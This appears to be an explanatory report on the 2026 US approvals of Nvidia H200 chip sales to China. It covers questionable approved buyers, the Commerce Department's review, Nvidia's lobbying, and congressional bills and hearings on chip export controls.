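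CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that, according to its sources, Teter spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He also helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member. Such lobbying is legal, and the association represents many companies besides Nvidia. But few of the officials reviewing Nvidia's applications probably spoke with Lutnick as often.

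The access had limits. Teter testified that in 2025 he asked about the investigation into Megaspeed. Kessler referred him to the enforcement staff, who replied that it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing case. Career officials seem to have handled at least that request properly.

### Approved companies with empty offices

The New York Times tested the review by visiting some of the companies that had passed it. At the listed address of New Matrix, a Chinese company with permission to build H200s into AI servers, its reporters found an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling on the northwestern edge of Beijing. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish translation of the Times article, reports little evidence that the company existed. New Matrix was 17 months old in November 2026, so it was probably less than a year old when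 Commerce approved it early that year.

Corporate records connect two of New Matrix's main owners to companies linked with Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). In 2024, Commerce put Wise Road on its Entity List of foreign firms that need special licenses. Two analysts told the Times they believed New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

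The Times had reported a similar case in September. Maginfra, a server company, had an office that appeared to be unused, and analysts linked the company to Inspur, a large server maker on the Entity List. Maginfra's approval had become public a month earlier, when Reuters reported that it and the telecommunications company ZTE could buy H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*. ZTE had pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran.

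| Company | What the Times found | Possible connection |
|---|---|---|
| Maginfra | Apparently unused office | Inspur, on the Entity List |
| New Matrix | Empty office, no listing in the building's directory | Wise Road, on the Entity List |
| Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology | Ownership ties | Chinese military suppliers |
| Shanghai Jiatang | Ownership ties | Chinese military suppliers |

The office may have been empty for innocent reasons. A company may not work at its registered address, and one hired to assemble servers might not rent space until its chips arrive, and China was blocking most H200 imports at the time. But BIS asks buyers to describe how they protect their sites, so a reviewer should have wanted to know where New Matrix would put the chips.

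The ownership ties are more troubling, though they do not prove a violation. The January rule excludes companies on the Entity List, but it does not automatically exclude every company whose owners also appear in the records of a listed firm's affiliates. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it suspended that rule in November for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Without that automatic barrier, BIS could still investigate who owned an applicant and refuse a license on that basis.

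According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix as facilitators for H200 sales. When lawmakers asked about reports that the two might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Such diversion matters under the January rule because BIS licenses particular users and excludes military ones. A chip passed from Alibaba to an army laboratory would reach an excluded user without leaving China.

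Mast called both firms "fake companies" when he released the licensing records, but he spoke only of what it would mean "if" BIS had approved them. The newspapers reported that it had. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure companies followed the license terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

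The Times findings suggest weak checking more than a missing review. Reporters found the problems by reading corporate records and visiting addresses. American officials have more trouble visiting sites in China, but they can read the same records and also have classified intelligence.

### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

Four of the approved buyers appear on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. Their licenses covered:

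150,000 (Tencent) + 75,000 (Alibaba) + 43,000 (Baidu) + 4,000 (BYD) = 272,000 chips

This is about 31% of the 879,868 chips BIS had approved by May. Inquisitr reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30%. He thinks the figure raises doubts about whether Commerce carried out a serious security review.

The dates weaken this argument somewhat, because BIS could not have taken account of a listing the Pentagon had not yet made. But Tencent had been on the list for about a year before the H200 program began, and its chips alone make up 17% of the total. The Defense Department also reviews license applications, so its officials had a chance to tell BIS about companies they were preparing to add.

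Commerce may also disagree with the Pentagon about what Tencent does. If the Pentagon opposed the Tencent licenses, Commerce overruled the department that had identified the company as a military risk. If it did not, either the Pentagon considered the conditions sufficient or its leaders saw no point in opposing a sale that Trump had approved.

According to the committee, every Nvidia and AMD application also listed the risk of diversion as "low". The companies may have supplied that rating, in which case they were assessing their own sales. If BIS agreed with it every time, the bureau gave the same rating to an established company such as Tencent and a new one that nobody could find at its address.

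### The case for the review

BIS's strongest defense is that it published the standards in advance. A spokesperson told Huamani and Rugaber that the January rule imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. The rule was open to public criticism, unlike the earlier assurance to Nvidia about the H20. BIS also told Congress about its decisions, including rejections, and said this showed a "long track record of transparency". The public saw the details only because the House committee voted to release them.

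The quantities also suggest that BIS was not under orders to approve everything. It had approved 26% of the chips that the companies requested, and under such orders it would probably have approved more. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told CNBC that this did not look like approving everything "willy nilly". By comparison, BIS denied only about 2% of all export license applications in fiscal year 2023, although that figure counts applications rather than chips, and some of the remaining H200 requests may still have been pending.

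The individual amounts suggest that BIS used a standard ceiling. Alibaba received 75,000 chips, exactly the per-license limit that Reuters' sources described, and Tencent and its subsidiaries received twice that. Baidu and BYD received less, perhaps because they asked for less or reviewers looked more closely at their needs.

A ceiling limits how much computing power China gets but does much less to control who gets it, which is the problem the Times reporters found. Cutting a request from 300,000 chips to 75,000 does not solve that problem if the company assembling the servers is a front.

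Kessler made a different argument in July 2026, when he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong. "Very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial," he said (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). That was accurate at the time, but sales rose sharply in the following months. Deliveries had been low mostly because Beijing limited them, and BIS had already permitted far more, so the small number is little evidence of the quality of the American review.

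Nvidia says its shipments were limited and legal and that BIS had authorized them. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told the Times that it "makes no sense" for China's military to depend on American technology. This may be true of weapons that have to work for decades, but it is less convincing for AI training, because a military laboratory could use the chips for a few months and keep the finished model.

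The president's authority is the administration's best answer to the complaint that the decision came before the review. A president who has listened to his advisers and decided to sell a chip does not need the Pentagon's permission, and he can reasonably expect BIS to carry out the policy without letting officials who dislike it delay every application. But his decision does not make a particular buyer safe, and ordinary license review remains the main way to identify unsafe buyers.

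### Staff, delays and enforcement

BIS was under strain before the first H200 application arrived. Reuters reported on August 1, 2025, that turmoil at the bureau had stalled thousands of license applications from American companies. One official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. In fiscal year 2023, BIS took an average of 38 days to decide a case. The Commerce Department replied that the bureau no longer rubber-stamped applications that raised serious security concerns.

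The delays could have affected the H200 review, because officers with too many cases have less time to trace the owners of a company such as New Matrix and depend more on what the exporter and the buyer tell them. If Kessler did push the H200 applications to the front, his staff had less time for other applications.

BIS has since increased its ability to investigate smuggling. It told the Times that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. But enforcement officers mostly deal with suspected violations, often after the chips have moved, while licensing officers decide whether to approve the buyer. The new hires would help with the approved companies only if BIS used them to check those companies before delivery.

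Other parts of the government have also struggled to get Commerce to tighten controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that his department had wanted export restrictions on Megaspeed, but that Commerce was in charge and its delay had frustrated him. This fits Caputo and Curi's account that Lutnick stalled chip curbs even after Trump had approved them. Trump said on November 20 that he had "not lost confidence" in Lutnick and that Lutnick had "done a very good job".

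## What have Congress and its committees done about it?

Congress has revealed details of the chip sales to China but is not known to have stopped any of them. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of the licenses, and in early December it questioned Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel under oath. Congressional leaders have agreed to add three export control bills to the annual defense bill. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to review sales of other advanced chips. Republicans have led much of this work, although a Republican president approved the sales.

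### What Congress can do about a chip sale

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) leaves licensing to the executive branch, and the Commerce Department does not have to tell Congress before it approves a chip sale. But a committee responsible for export controls can see license files if its chair or senior minority member asks for them. Companies submit those files in confidence, so the committee may publish them only if its full membership decides that keeping them secret would be contrary to the national interest. Committees can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and Congress can change the law.

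The Arms Export Control Act normally requires the president to notify Congress 30 days before approving a large arms sale, or 15 days for NATO members and a few other close partners. Congress can block the sale by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate did not have the votes to override him. In practice, advance notice mainly gives lawmakers time to ask questions and press for changes.

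### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants a similar procedure for chips. He introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19, 2025, 11 days after Trump announced the H200 sales. According to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), the draft covered sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20.

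The committee approved a revised version in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that the revised bill required a license to export chips above a certain power and let Congress block the license by joint resolution. It also banned selling countries of concern any chips above a second, higher threshold. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* reports that the ban would have kept Blackwell chips out of China for two years, as part of a bipartisan agreement.

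Mast's bill did not ban H200 sales. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced a bill that would, but he supported Mast's because it would delay the sales and let Congress review them. Democrats also proposed adding a statement that selling the H200 to China endangers national security. The committee's Republicans were willing to have the sales reviewed, but they rejected the statement in a party-line vote.

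### The arguments over congressional review

David Sacks endorsed a social media post claiming that the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China. Laura Loomer also opposed the bill. Their objection has some merit because Trump uses export controls in negotiations, and a foreign leader would know that Congress might delay or block what he had promised.

Darrell Issa, the California Republican who voted present, told the committee that "Congress is not a good regulator" and that a review at the end of the licensing process could hold up chip production. He suggested moving the review to the beginning. That would reduce the delay, but lawmakers would have to judge a sale before the agencies had worked out its conditions.

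Opponents also repeated the administration's argument for the sales, that the chips are not Nvidia's best and keep China dependent on American technology. That argument supports approving a sale, but it is not a reason to approve one without telling Congress first.

Mast compared chips to weapons, asking why lawmakers would not want to know what "AI arms dealers" hoped to sell to America's adversaries, according to Axios. He and other sponsors also presented the bill as support for Trump's limits on the most advanced chips, and Mast said the administration had given technical help with the text. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, said that "influencers at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists" had spread lies about the bill.

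The sponsors are right that a ban on Blackwell sales matches the policy Trump adopted in November 2025. But it would also stop him from changing that policy, and the review would apply to the H200 sales he approved, so Sacks was correct that the bill would reduce the president's freedom. The sponsors want that limit for chips they consider comparable to weapons. Mast openly disagreed with Sacks on the H200, writing in a reply quoted by Roll Call that Sacks was free to recommend the sales to Trump but that he himself advised against them.

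### American customers first

The GAIN AI Act, an earlier proposal by Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other adversaries. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of its defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

Nvidia opposed the measure with White House support. The company said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, because it never deprived American customers to serve others. Jensen Huang said in December 2025 that the bill would harm the United States more than the AI diffusion rule. At a Senate hearing a year later, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill.

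Banks lost the vote but got part of what he wanted. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which carries his announcement, says the H200 rule of January 2026 adopted the bill's core principles. The rule does require exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. But the administration can withdraw the rule without asking Congress, which it could not do with a law.

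### Tracking chips after they leave

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House to address chip diversion, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. The bill would require Commerce to set up security mechanisms for exported advanced chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). These could include tracking a chip's location or monitoring a customer's inventory. Because the requirement is not limited to adversaries, it could also apply to chips in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which are not among the countries of concern covered by the AI OVERWATCH Act's restrictions.

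One objection to tracking features is that they make Chinese and other foreign buyers suspicious of American chips. China's internet regulator raised the possibility of tracking when it questioned Nvidia about the H20 in 2025. But testimony in December 2026 by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, about the company's standards strengthened the case for some kind of check. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen it as a sign of smuggling if the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips could not be confirmed.

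Nvidia has since moved toward chip tracking on its own. On November 30, 2026, it announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

### The defense bill

Sponsors put their proposals into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers added the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

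The Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act shortened the Blackwell ban to 18 months. Before approving exports of less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that they would not reduce American supply, break existing controls on users or give unauthorized parties remote access. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill.

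Mills (2026) reported in September, in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, that the two companies had lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) for a defense bill without the provisions, warning of harm to the chip industry.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He gave it on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The agreed package combines the 18-month ban with a 30-day period in which Congress could block licenses for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers. Negotiators weakened the MATCH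 Act so that companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

| Bill | Main requirement | Main opponents | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months, and 30 days' review of other advanced chips | Sacks, Nvidia, AMD | Leaders have agreed to include it in the defense bill |
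| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips | Chip companies, as part of their lobbying on the defense bill | Leaders have agreed to include it in the defense bill |
| GAIN AI Act | American customers get advanced chips first | Nvidia, with White House support | Dropped in 2025, with a similar condition in the H200 rule |

Congress still had to vote on the final defense bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in it because he wants the defense spending. That may be a little too confident, since Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020. But Congress overrode him within days, so a veto might not block the chip measures. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure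 AI, an advocacy group, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He made that estimate around the time Scott's approval removed a major obstacle.

### Why Mast published the license records

On November 19, 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Brian Mast used the committee's power under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to release the records of Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell chips to China. The records showed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved about a quarter of the chips requested. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

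The announcement emphasizes the military-linked buyers and the possible smuggling fronts. Publishing those details let outsiders compare the government's approvals with corporate records and the Pentagon's list. It also helped Mast politically by giving him concrete examples of sales that Congress had learned about too late to question, while negotiators were still deciding whether to keep his bill in the defense package.

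Publication can show Chinese competitors how many chips Nvidia hoped to sell, and companies may be less candid in their applications if they expect lawmakers to publish them. The requirement for a committee decision is meant to make lawmakers weigh these harms against the public's interest in knowing.

### What the Nvidia inquiries are examining

Mast is working with two other Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of the select committee on China and Rick Crawford of the Intelligence Committee. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026), they said they wanted to examine a possible breach of national security and Nvidia's role in giving "dangerous PRC actors" access to advanced chips. Their inquiry includes Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed and Huang's ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom lawmakers suspect of working for Chinese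 intelligence.

Huang testified on December 1. Teter testified the next day and described how Chinese companies had commented on the H200 conditions. Huang accepted that chip smuggling had occurred, though in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he also said he was unfamiliar with the military uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the government on them. That is awkward because the government's licensing system relies partly on what exporters certify about their customers.

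Mast and Moolenaar published the transcript on December 4. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), they accuse Huang of "willful blindness" and count 138 answers of "I do not recall". They also urge Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year.

Democrats have focused more on the administration. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Huang testified that the administration asked Nvidia to donate to the new White House ballroom. Nvidia donated shortly before Trump allowed the H200 sales. Meeks did not claim that the donation bought the approval, and the timing alone doesn't prove that it did, since Huang had been lobbying for sales to China all year. Meeks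 also questioned Trump's statement that a thorough investigation had cleared Huang, because Huang testified that no one from the administration had contacted him or Nvidia's staff.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, after backing out of a hearing planned for December 10. The committee voted on December 3 to let Scott subpoena him if he does not appear. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the measure, and no senator objected aloud, according to *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing* (Faisal, 2026).

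### Has any of this changed a sale?

Congress most clearly affected the terms of the H200 sales, through the rule's protection for American customers. It had less effect on the number of chips that reached China, which Beijing's import restrictions kept low. Nvidia announced its halt in licensed shipments on November 17, the same day the House chairmen announced the interviews, so congressional pressure may have contributed to the halt along with Beijing's restrictions.

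The November rule on remote access is another possible result. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. But Trump had reportedly approved new curbs several times before then, so the scandal and the inquiries may have sped up a rule that other officials already wanted.

Congress has had little visible effect on the Gulf sales. BIS exempted G42 from licensing in July 2026, the same month lawmakers added the three chip bills to the defense bill.

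If the AI OVERWATCH Act had been in force in early 2026, lawmakers could have learned of Tencent's H200 licenses before BIS issued them. To stop the sale, they would still have needed to pass a joint resolution, probably with two-thirds of both chambers to override a Trump veto. The Blackwell ban would be stronger because it would apply automatically, and Trump would need a new law to lift it early.

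### What the 2026 election changes

The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, and the new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027. In any chamber where they have a majority, they will choose the committee chairs, schedule hearings and have the votes for subpoenas. As the committee's senior Democrat, Meeks can already ask for license files, but he cannot publish them without its approval.

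Democratic chairs would probably focus more on Trump, Lutnick and BIS than on Nvidia. Meeks has said he wants to know why the administration did not vet H200 applications carefully, and he called the interview with Huang "just the start" of overdue oversight. Subpoenas could help Democrats pursue questions about World Liberty Financial that they have so far raised in letters. The White House could resist by claiming executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal advice confidential. A court fight over the records could take years.

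The election makes less difference to legislation, because Trump keeps his veto and the chip bills already have support in both parties. A more immediate problem for their sponsors is that any bill not passed by the end of the current Congress expires and would have to be reintroduced.
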